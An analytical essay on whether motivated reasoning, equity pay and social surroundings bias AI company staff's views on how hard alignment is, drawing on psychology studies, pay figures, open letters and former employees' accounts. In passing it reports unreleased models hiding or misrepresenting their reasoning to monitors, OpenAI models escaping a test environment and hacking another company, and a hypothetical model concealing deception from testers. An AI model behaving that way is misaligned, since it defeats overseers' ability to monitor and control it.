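Lawyers seem susceptible to motivated reasoning too. Stark and Milyavsky, in *The Role of Need for Cognitive Closure*, report that earlier research found both lawyers and law students prone to overconfidence and self-serving views of fairness when they represent a client. Babcock and colleagues suggest that practice may not correct this, because a negotiator would have to lose repeatedly in court to discover the bias, and might then blame the judges.

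Herd concludes from the wider literature that intelligence, knowledge and skill don't usually reduce bias, since they help people defend a conclusion as well as correct it. Some researchers had made the stronger claim that expertise increases bias. The best-known example is what Dan Kahan called motivated numeracy, in which people who were better with numbers disagreed more along party lines about data on a political topic. Herd writes that such effects have not replicated. Taber and Lodge's results can't establish the claim, because their most knowledgeable participants also held the strongest views. Another famous finding, the backfire effect, in which evidence against a belief strengthens it, has mostly failed to replicate too, and seems to have been largely confined to a question about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

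Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that experts can rely on intuition if their field has stable patterns, they have had enough practice, and they get quick and clear feedback, as chess players and firefighters do. Researchers who try to stop a current model from misbehaving get some such feedback, but Herd points out that there is little or none on the broad questions about alignment.

### How an unbiased person could give the same answers

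Many of the studies Herd reviews compare people by their politics instead of randomly assigning them a side. This makes the results harder to interpret, because Little's proof, described earlier, implies that people with no preference about the answer could have produced the same results if their prior beliefs differed.

For example, suppose Maya works for an AI company and Tom works for a campaign group. Both think there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy. They read that a developer retrained a model and it stopped deceiving its testers. Both consider this result 90% likely if alignment is easy. Maya considers it only 30% likely if alignment is hard, because simple retraining shouldn't solve a hard problem. Tom considers it 90% likely even if alignment is hard, because a dangerous model would learn to hide its deception. By Bayes' rule, Maya moves to 75% and Tom stays at 50%.

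An observer who knows only where Maya and Tom work will think each is interpreting the result to suit their employer, although neither has let a wish influence their judgment. Alternatively, Maya might have agreed with Tom that the result told them nothing, and moved to 75% because it was welcome news. Her estimates before and after the result would be the same in both cases. To distinguish the cases, the observer would need to ask them in advance what they expected a dangerous model to do in the test. Asking how hard they thought alignment was wouldn't help, since both would say 50%.

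People can also have good reasons to resist a new argument. A commenter on Herd's essay observed that someone who has examined a hundred objections to their view and found them weak can reasonably expect the next one to be weak too. Herd accepts that this can be rational given what the person knows, but he doubts that it is fully rational, since equally intelligent people can end up disagreeing because they happened to encounter different arguments first.

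Random assignment avoids Little's problem because it is unrelated to what participants already believe. The debaters on the two sides started with the same beliefs on average, so different priors can't explain the gap that appeared later. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) used random assignment to study how people judge misinformation. They gave participants a personality test, told them falsely that their results matched the character of a particular nation, and put them on that nation's "team". Even this trivial loyalty had a small effect on their judgments. Celniker and Ditto instead measured people's prior beliefs, and found that preferences had an effect separate from that of prior beliefs.

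An experiment that randomly assigns roles can show that a role changed people's beliefs, but it may not show how. A role can affect beliefs even when no one wants a particular conclusion, as the debaters' one-sided preparation illustrates. Hutmacher and colleagues list the difficulty of distinguishing motivated reasoning from other processes as one of three open questions in the field. Herd thinks motivation probably accounts for a good part of the observed bias, though he calls the direct evidence limited.

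### Multiplying eight biases together

Herd considers four stages at which bias can enter: framing the question, then selecting, judging and remembering evidence. He counts each stage twice, once for a person's own bias and once for the influence of people they trust. Most of the effects at each stage are modest, but Herd argues that they could still produce a large error on a question as complicated as alignment, because someone who selects evidence in a biased way then judges and remembers it in a biased way too.

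Herd expresses each of the eight biases as a Bayes factor, a number that multiplies the odds, then multiplies the eight factors together. To allow for biases that don't all point the same way, he keeps only 70% of the amount by which the product exceeds 1. The table gives his results for someone who would say 50% if they weighed the evidence fairly.

| Bias | Very careful thinker | Careful about what they read | Typical thinker | Motivated, in an echo chamber |
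|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (counted twice) | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Selecting, own | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Selecting, social | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Judging (counted twice) | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Remembering (counted twice) | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Product of all eight | 1.55 | 2.86 | 9.01 | 63.5 |
| After the 70% adjustment | 1.39 | 2.30 | 6.60 | 44.7 |
| A fair 50% becomes | 58% | 69% | 86% | 97% |

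The second column is Herd's caricature of an average scientist, and the third represents the average participant in a psychology study. He stresses that the figures are very uncertain and invites readers to substitute their own.

Several of the inputs are guesses. Herd calls the framing figures a "pure wild guess" and bases the social ones mainly on the assumption that other people's influence is about as strong as a person's own bias. Framing and the social factors make up about 60% of the typical thinker's total on the log-odds scale. Keeping only the three factors with some basis in experiments (1.9 for selecting, 1.12 for judging and 1.1 for remembering) raises a fair 50% to about 66% instead of 86%.

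The largest of those three is also the hardest to justify. It comes from Hart's odds ratio, which describes what people choose to read, but Herd treats it as the strength of evidence. Suppose someone reads eight articles that support their view and four that oppose it. If the articles are independent and each changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, the four extra supporting articles multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5. If the factor is 1.05, they multiply the odds by only about 1.2. The reading ratio is two to one in both cases, so it can't determine the size of the bias by itself. In practice, the eighth supporting article will mostly repeat the first seven, and readers who know they have been choosing agreeable titles can allow for that. Herd also acknowledges that specialists usually know all the main arguments. They select which ones to take seriously, and the studies of article titles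 don't measure that.

The model also assumes that all eight biases push in the same direction. Every factor is above 1, and the 70% adjustment reduces the total but cannot reverse it. But a pessimist at an optimistic company has colleagues who recommend optimistic evidence and interpret it optimistically. If the typical thinker's social factors opposed their personal ones, the two sets would nearly cancel (about 2.9 against 3.1), and a fair estimate of 50% would become about 49%. One person's wishes can also conflict. A safety researcher may want the problem to be serious enough to justify her career while hoping that nothing terrible happens.

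Herd's model can fit almost any disagreement, depending on which columns are chosen. Two people who started from a fair 50% and were biased in opposite directions would have odds that differed by a factor of about 2 if both were very careful, 44 if both were typical, and 2,000 if both lived in echo chambers. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration, at 0.1% and 25%, had odds that differed by a factor of about 330. The model can produce a gap that large, but it can't show that bias caused the gap or which group was closer to the truth.

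Herd roughly checks his totals against a 57-point difference between Republicans and Democrats on whether the 2020 US election was stolen. That comparison has the weakness Little identified, since the two groups also had different prior beliefs and trusted different sources. Herd's general point is more secure than his numbers. If several biases push beliefs in the same direction, an experiment that measures only one of them will understate their combined effect.

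### From students and partisans to alignment researchers

Participants in these experiments are mostly students or people doing small paid tasks online, and they usually think about the question for minutes, while alignment researchers think about theirs for years. The extra time gives researchers more chances to come across a good objection, but Taber and Lodge's participants used their extra time mainly to attack what they disagreed with.

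Researchers' beliefs are also a bigger part of who they are. Hutmacher and colleagues consider a belief's importance to a person's identity the best available guide to how strong motivated reasoning will be. A student who plays a motorcyclist for an hour has little to lose by admitting that the driver has a good case, whereas a researcher known for a particular argument may lose their reputation by admitting that it is wrong. But someone can strongly want a particular answer and also strongly want to be right. Many alignment researchers believe that a mistake could be disastrous, which gives them a very different reason to be accurate than a 50-euro prize would.

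A more basic difference is that experimenters assign participants their roles, while researchers choose their own. The experiments therefore show how a role affects people who had no reason to prefer it. Many safety researchers and campaigners already held their beliefs when they took up the work, so their role can only have caused later changes in those beliefs. If the effect in the lawsuit experiments depends on learning one's side before seeing the evidence, a role should have the largest effect on people who first study alignment after they are hired, such as an engineer who joins an AI company from another industry and learns about the subject from her new colleagues.

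It is also harder to say what researchers want to believe. The students gained from a high award or a low one, and the debaters gained from winning. For a safety researcher, the flattering answer is that alignment is moderately hard, and a bias towards that answer is hard to distinguish from ordinary caution.

People who work for a cause may also have biases they don't try to remove. Cusimano and Lombrozo questioned the common assumption that people always think of themselves as objective in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (2023). In two surveys, of 122 and 225 people in the United States, participants felt justified in believing things they considered morally good to believe, even when they thought they lacked evidence. In further experiments, people noticed that moral concerns had biased their reasoning and still thought they had reasoned as they should.

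None of those surveys asked about AI, but people on both sides could plausibly feel the same temptation. A campaigner might feel that believing alignment is easy would be irresponsible, and an engineer who hopes AI will cure diseases might feel that pessimism would betray the patients. Both can act on these concerns without changing their probability estimates. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% can still demand strict safety tests, because 5% is very high for a catastrophe. If they say 30% because that seems more responsible to believe, anyone who relies on their estimate will be misled about the evidence.

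## Pay, equity and conduct at AI companies

The students and debaters in those experiments stood to win small sums for a short task. Employees of frontier AI companies often hold shares in their employer that could make them rich. Some of these employees judge whether a new model is safe enough to release. If they call it unsafe and the company acts on that judgment, their shares may lose value.

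Adam Scholl described this conflict of interest in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), arguing that nearly everyone at AI companies, including the people who would have to warn of danger, receives a substantial part of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. Scholl suspects that alignment is hard, but his argument doesn't depend on that. Even if alignment is easy, he wrote, companies may still need to get the basics right for people to survive.

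The incentive applies to some judgements more than others. Holding back a product lowers a company's share price, but an employee's private belief that the long-term problem is hard does not. An evaluator could believe that nobody knows how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and still be too quick to approve next month's model. Staff statements about alignment in general therefore test Scholl's concern only indirectly.

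### How much money is at stake

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. About half the staff pledge shares to charity through a programme in which the company adds more. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion. If the donors were half of the roughly 5,600 people who listed Anthropic as their employer on LinkedIn that July, they pledged about $8 million each on average. They also kept other shares. Early employees probably have far more than recent ones.

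Pledging shares to charity reduces an employee's personal stake but gives her another reason to want a high share price. According to an Anthropic employee, the company adds three shares for each one that a relatively early employee pledges, on up to half of their equity, and one share for each one that a later employee pledges, on up to a quarter. The table shows what a 10% fall in the share price would cost for every $1 million in shares an employee started with.

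| Employee | Own loss | Charities' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no pledge | $100,000 | $0 |
| Later employee, pledges 25% | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| Early employee, pledges 50% | $50,000 | $200,000 |

The pledge halves the early employee's own loss, but the causes she chose would lose four times as much as she would. Whether the pledge makes her more or less biased depends on what she cares about. Cusimano and Lombrozo's experiments suggest that she might also be more willing to excuse a bias that serves a good cause.

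A 10% fall is realistic, since the shares dropped 8.5% on their second day of trading. Most holders can't yet protect themselves by selling, because they have to wait up to 180 days after the share sale.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In the October 2026 filing for the share sale, the company described these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, put the founders' total holdings at about $99 billion at the latest private price. By the time of the sale, the pledged equity was worth $112 billion, which implies total holdings of about $140 billion. If all seven keep their pledges, they will still have about $4 billion each on average.

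### The exchange under Carlsmith's post

Joe Carlsmith, whose six-step model gave a 5% chance of catastrophe, left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he named several ways the job could affect his judgement. The company might be an echo chamber, and people absorb the opinions around them. He might come to rely on the salary, and equity might make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to stay in touch with people who held other views and to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave.

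He also wrote that the technology had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the best available plan was to get lucky or have weaker AI systems solve the problem. Working out that plan in detail had made him more pessimistic. He published all this before his first day, so outsiders have a record that could help separate self-selection from later influence. If his estimate falls in a few years, they can ask him what evidence changed it. He declined to promise that his estimate wouldn't move towards his colleagues' views, since he might learn something from them.

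In the comments, Scholl asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking equity. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and pointed out that it doesn't require self-deception, because a shareholder can see that stopping would be best for the world and still not want to lose the money. He decided to accept the equity for the time being, partly for what he could donate and partly for ordinary reasons such as security and family, and to reconsider once he understood his role better.

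An Anthropic employee who holds equity in the company argued that the equity has little effect on their decisions. They had pledged half of it and could not recall thinking about its value when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. They also gave an argument that doesn't rely on introspection. Colleagues had pledged much larger sums to similar causes, so someone who cared about those causes would have almost as strong a reason to want the company to succeed commercially, even without owning any shares. The social and professional environment seemed to the employee a far larger source of bias. They guessed that even the choice between living in Berkeley and San Francisco affects a person's attitude to these questions at least ten times as much as equity does.

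A critic replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions, so not having thought about the money is poor evidence that it had no effect. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to suspect an effect and listed other pressures: a stable, high-status job, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of being an insider.

The critic is right about introspection, since motivated reasoning is largely unconscious. But the employee's claim about social surroundings has some experimental support. The debaters came to believe their assigned side with no shares at stake, and people in the boring-task experiment persuaded themselves less when the payment was larger. Neither the critic nor the employee cited a comparison between staff with equity and staff paid in cash, so the ten-to-one ratio remains a guess.

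The argument about colleagues' pledges also implies that taking equity away from one evaluator would remove little of the bias, but only because everyone around her shares it. TechCrunch estimated that the company's matching contributions would add about $53 billion to the employees' $23 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would therefore cost their chosen causes about $7.6 billion. Another commenter concluded that employees should refuse equity and plan how to cope with their friends' influence, and added that AI pessimists need such a plan too.

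### Whom the company hires

Anthropic tries to gauge candidates' motives before hiring them. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (August 2026) described a culture interview that every candidate goes through. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered only a general question about trade-offs between safety and revenue. A former employee said the company suggests questions to interviewers but doesn't fully script them. Two former employees said the question about the stock had not always been part of the process, although online posts suggest that candidates heard it in 2025.

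The question may put off a few people who care mainly about money, but it is easy to answer insincerely. Some applicants to AI companies pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, and a coached candidate will probably know which answer the interviewer wants. One person who admitted they would not be happy if the stock became worthless thought the interviewer disliked the reply. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

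The interview also makes employees' later statements harder to interpret. A company that prefers candidates who can imagine it shutting down for safety reasons will employ more people who take the danger seriously, or who know how to sound as if they do. Their concern is then evidence about the hiring process as well as about alignment. This selection works against the effect that Scholl expects from equity, and a survey of staff would show only the combined effect.

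### What sponsorship does to medical research

Researchers have measured the effect of commercial interests much more carefully in medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers, most of which compared drug or device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies find that a product works, a ratio of 1.27 means about 64% of sponsored studies do. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

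On the usual checks, the sponsored studies followed up patients about as well as other studies, and more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. However, their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. A sponsor can influence the outcome through, for example, how researchers frame the question, design the study, analyse the data and choose which results to report (Medical Xpress, 2017). An AI company makes similar choices when it tests its own model, such as which dangers to look for, how hard to push the model and how much to publish. A reader who checks only whether the tests were competently run could miss bias in those choices.

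Part of the difference in medicine may come from selection, because manufacturers may prefer to pay for trials of products that already look promising. The Cochrane reviewers nevertheless attribute the difference to bias.

The size of the effect is hard to apply to beliefs about alignment. A shift from 50% to 64% changes the odds by a factor of about 1.7, compared with the factor of 15 between MIRI and OpenAI staff in 2021. If pay had only that much influence, it would explain little of the disagreement. But opinions about systems nobody has built leave more room for bias than a drug trial, which has patients, a comparison group and an outcome that researchers define in advance. However, employees who think AI might kill them and their families have a strong personal reason to get the answer right.

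The medical figures apply best to a company's safety tests on a particular model, where the company is testing its own product and a favourable result leads to sales. Medicine has many independent studies to compare with sponsored ones, but few outsiders can test a frontier model before its release, so it would be hard to calculate an equivalent ratio for AI.

### Whether employees call alignment easy

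Several prominent employees of AI companies have called alignment hard. If equity made people optimistic about alignment in general, company staff would tend to call it easy, especially those with the most shares. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted a reply from Evan Hubinger, who by then led the company's alignment science team. Hubinger agreed with Coxon, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His comment about the plan is more useful here than the percentage because it is directly about difficulty.

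OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had expressed a similar view shortly before. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that he believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising highly capable systems, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned about AI. Senior people usually hold more equity, so this is the opposite of what we would expect if equity made people less concerned. But they also tend to know more about unreleased models, and many joined when the company was small and attracted mainly people who were worried about AI. Marks was giving his impression and did not cite a survey.

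A much larger group of employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at its launch on July 28 (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the total soon passed 1,200. They warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did the chief scientist of Meta AI and Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment.

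The letter is good evidence that some people at the top of these companies are concerned, but weaker evidence of what the average employee thinks. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduced a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures by the number of staff on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
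| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and its AI unit DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

People who didn't sign may have disagreed, but they may also have been too busy or never received the letter. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people. Signing was also fairly safe, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, which both endorsed the letter.

The letter was worded broadly enough for people with very different beliefs about alignment's difficulty to sign it. Signatories asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown. Jan Leike signed even though he had argued the same year that alignment increasingly looks solvable. Among the other signatories, a Google DeepMind researcher wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. An OpenAI employee said alignment needs continual investment, and foresaw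 "a thousand beautiful futures". Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was "softpedaling" and that the phrase "develop security measures" makes the problem sound tractable by normal means. Mowshowitz agreed that the text was deliberately ambiguous, but thought this was acceptable in exchange for so many signatures.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that by November many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be made safe to release. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to these sources, some of the models hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

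This report bears more directly on Scholl's argument than the letter does, because withholding a model could cost shareholders money. It suggests that equity doesn't stop many employees from reaching an unwelcome conclusion. It doesn't show how many kept quiet, since people who are worried have more reason to talk to a journalist, and Mills gave no count of those who disagreed. Her sources also feared that executives would put profit before safety. If the sources are right, the bias may matter most among the few people who make the final decision.

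### Optimism from inside the companies

Company leaders have also made optimistic statements, though they often qualified them. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the idea that developers would have no way to control the technology. Later that year Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said he was very optimistic about aligning AI up to the level of human intelligence but concerned about what would happen beyond it. Leike made a similar distinction in his 2026 essay.

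These remarks only partly fit the prediction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Amodei also said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The two statements are compatible, because AI can also cause disasters if people misuse it or if developers fail to use an existing method of control.

Anthropic's filing for its share sale is a better place to look for convenient optimism, because the company wrote it for prospective investors. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical matter, and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He is a critic who wants AI companies to be more explicit about extinction, so another reader might find the filing franker. Still, it contrasts sharply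 with Hubinger's post six weeks earlier. Companies may emphasise different beliefs to different audiences, which would be a bias in communication rather than in belief.

Less prominent employees may also be more optimistic than the public statements suggest. Just before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith had the impression that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the median person there, among both leaders and staff. Marks's remark about seniority implies that junior employees are less concerned. Neither gave figures. If newer employees are calmer, it might be because they know less, or because the company has grown and now attracts people with more ordinary reasons for taking a job.

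### Dangerous, but safest in our hands

An employee can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still feel comfortable building it, as long as she also believes the danger would be greater if her company left the field to others. That second belief lets her accept almost any evidence about how hard alignment is without having to change jobs.

Carlsmith thought that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow any company to develop superintelligence with current knowledge, and that the only viable justification for trying was that someone else might do it anyway. But he felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. A company that takes safety seriously can do alignment research on the strongest models, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He thought these benefits probably outweighed the harm Anthropic did by intensifying the race, though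 he was less sure of this than he would have liked.

He also saw weaknesses in the comparison. If Anthropic didn't exist, its staff would be doing something else, and some of that work might be more useful. He was wary of arguments that relied on the company doing the right thing when this would badly damage its business.

A bias here would be hard to detect. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% with her company in the race and 22% without it. She then has a good reason to stay. If an unbiased estimate for the world without her company were 18%, she would have a good reason to leave. Surveys collect only the first figure, so her answer would be 20% in either case, and she could sincerely sign the letter and warn the public.

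Staff at several companies can each believe that their own company is the most responsible, but at most one group can be right. Their disagreement doesn't show which groups are wrong, or that anyone reasoned badly. Self-selection would also produce it, because safety-minded people prefer to work for the company they already trust most. Carlsmith said he was more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have been joining some of its competitors.

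The same reasoning can attract people who have become more worried. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026. Semafor described him as having long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. As he took the post, he said he now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That belief makes the work look more urgent, but serving in the post can't have caused it, because he already held it when he joined.

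### Whether warnings can serve a company

All this evidence counts against the prediction only if a warning goes against the employer's interests. Critics quoted by Axios dispute that, saying Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour established companies. Axios reported that when Hubinger posted his estimate a few weeks before the share sale, many people saw either a public relations disaster or calculated "fear marketing".

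Warnings could help a company by suggesting that its models are powerful, attracting employees who care about safety, and leading to rules that also bind its competitors. The last benefit fits the letter particularly well. An industry-wide slowdown would put each company at less of a disadvantage than stopping alone, and on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic would not pace its development by itself. However, someone who sincerely believed that stopping alone would let a more reckless rival take the lead would also ask for an industry-wide slowdown.

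The filing counts against the theory that warnings are marketing. If talk of extinction raised the value of the stock, the company would have had good reason to present it to investors, but Mowshowitz found very little of it there. The theory also doesn't fit employees who warn anonymously very well, since anonymity makes it harder to win personal credit. Axios added that its reporters had been talking for months to dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly frightened. The shares sold at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 that Anthropic had originally advertised, so investors weren't noticeably put off. But many other things affect a share price, so this can't show whether the warnings helped.

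One commenter under Carlsmith's post suggested that such warnings are more credible from someone with equity, because they go against that person's financial interest. Another replied that equity probably matters little to an audience outside the company, but could make a warning more persuasive inside it. Colleagues know that a delay would cost them all money, while the public can't easily tell what is good for the business and often assumes that talk of extinction helps it.

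A company's conduct would be more convincing than its words if outsiders could tell what the company gave up. Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology and lost government contracts, and it limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. But Axios noted that neither decision clearly reduced overall revenue. After the dispute with the military, Anthropic's Claude app reached first place in the US app store. In reply to Mills, Anthropic pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow for more security, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

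Even a decision not to release a model is ambiguous. Some of the people Mills spoke to want the leading companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell products and services based on them instead of access to the models. A company that did this would give up some sales but keep its best research tool from competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". If staff are right that they can't reliably control these models, using them within the company is dangerous too, and stopping that use would be much more expensive than withholding release.

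## What researchers say about their own past reasoning

Several people who worked on AI for years have described how they reasoned at the time, and some say where they went wrong. Their accounts include details missing from surveys and pay figures. Accounts from people who left AI companies need to be sorted by their reasons for leaving, because they may have come to think alignment is harder, lost faith in the company, or only decided to do something different.

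### Bengio's two accounts

Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the deep learning behind today's AI systems, long played down colleagues' warnings about where it might lead. In an open letter to other researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he called this motivated reasoning and said he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He had told himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote, and that others would certainly find solutions in time. When ChatGPT came out, he could no longer reconcile these beliefs with what he saw.

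Bengio had told the story in more detail three years earlier, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, and had given evidence a larger part in it. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about controlling advanced AI and understood the argument, but did not feel that it affected his own career. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures, and he found some, but within a month or two its performance impressed him. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

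In the 2023 version, he first changed his forecast of when AI would arrive, then changed his mind about how hard alignment is after studying the subject. Someone with no wish to protect their work could have done the same. Many AI researchers had expected slow progress, and ChatGPT surprised them too. The best sign of motivated reasoning is that between 2019 and 2022 he knew Russell's argument and was glad that some people studied safety, but he assumed they would succeed and didn't look into whether they could. Even this has an innocent explanation, since a problem that seems a century away is easy to postpone.

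In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio wrote that he would really like someone to convince him there was no need to worry, so wishful thinking doesn't explain why he became worried. He admitted in a 2023 essay that biases probably still affected his thinking, and he asked people with strong opinions on either side to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

The 2026 letter asks researchers to leave their companies, and a frank confession makes that request more persuasive. Bengio may be entirely sincere, but he wrote the 2023 essay within months of changing his mind, so it is probably the better record of how that happened.

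### Zarkesh on distrust of competitors

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a team that built research infrastructure, and left around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he describes how a belief he considers sincere can distort later judgments. Employees who think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to accept compromises on safety that help it stay there. This justification depends on a low opinion of the competitors, so anyone who starts to think better of OpenAI will find it harder to defend Anthropic's contribution to the race.

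Zarkesh already doubted that Anthropic was good for the world when he resigned, but he didn't see how far his own motivated reasoning went until he had left. He had been surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning people who shared many of his biases. He found it deeply unsettling that work he was proud of might have made the world worse. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic离职研究员* (2026) that he had called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there. He had noticed the conformity, but he hadn't noticed that distrust might be turning possible partners into enemies.

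He changed his mind about how a world with Anthropic compares with one without it, a comparison that surveys of catastrophe estimates don't measure. He doesn't say he used to underestimate how hard alignment is.

Outsiders can check some of his evidence. He recalls that the company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. His theory predicts this kind of drift. But leaders who had good evidence that their competitors were careless, or that one company's restraint achieved nothing, might have made the same changes.

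His doubts grew after he left. He had hundreds of conversations with staff at other companies, people in AI safety and journalists, and he probably learned things from them that he couldn't have learned at Anthropic. But he had also changed peer groups, and he now had a reason to want to believe he was right to resign. The random-assignment experiments suggest that taking a side can change beliefs within minutes. Still, his letter praises Anthropic for costly decisions, such as delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work, and warns that OpenAI may favour rules that suit its own competitive position.

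### Benton and Coxon

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he doesn't report any bias in his earlier reasoning. He thinks AI agents smarter than any human may exist within a couple of years, with aims that differ from their overseers' and abilities that nobody can effectively constrain. He doesn't present this as a new opinion.

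Benton says he joined METR, which assesses AI systems independently, because he thought he could do most good there. He thinks competition pushes every frontier AI company to invest too little in safety, and he doubts that governments will slow AI development while only the companies can see what their strongest systems do. This explanation suits his new employer, but he may well have chosen METR because he already believed it, which would be self-selection.

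Jacob Coxon worked on making models more capable, not on safety. He spent about three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. According to TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he resigned not over a single discovery but because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and AI was not under control. OpenAI's models had recently broken out of their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, which made it seem plausible to him that AI could escape human control. He now considers that the default outcome within a couple of years unless people act. This is at least partly a change in his belief about how hard alignment is, although the speed of progress seems to have mattered as much.

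He also described a slower, emotional change, saying it takes time to accept that there is a decent chance of everything going wrong. The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, summarised him as telling New York Magazine that the job had at first felt like any other mathematical research, and that he had thought he could leave questions of philosophy and strategy to other people. Bengio's account of his own earlier career is similar. Both men remember leaving safety to others more than they remember weighing the evidence and getting the answer wrong. Under Herd's model, this would be a bias in framing.

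In his resignation thread, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. But Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. Amodei said in an interview that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic, but Coxon disavowed this almost immediately (So8res, 2026, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*).

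| Person | Belief about difficulty | Belief about the companies | Decision about what to do | Past bias reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Changed: he had assumed others would solve the problem in time | Not the main change | Turned to reducing AI risk | Motivated reasoning |
| Zarkesh | No change described | Changed: less sure that Anthropic does good, and less suspicious of OpenAI | Left, and urges the companies to cooperate | Motivated reasoning |
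| Benton | No change described | No clear change | Moved to independent assessment | None |
| Coxon | Partly changed, along with his view of the speed of progress | Sees both as irresponsible for racing | Left, and calls for a slower pace | Slow to accept the danger emotionally |

Only Bengio says that motivated reasoning affected a belief about difficulty. New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are consistent with Zarkesh's letter. According to 不懂经's summary, the former employees knew about the risks when they joined, and some joined because of them, but they later lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

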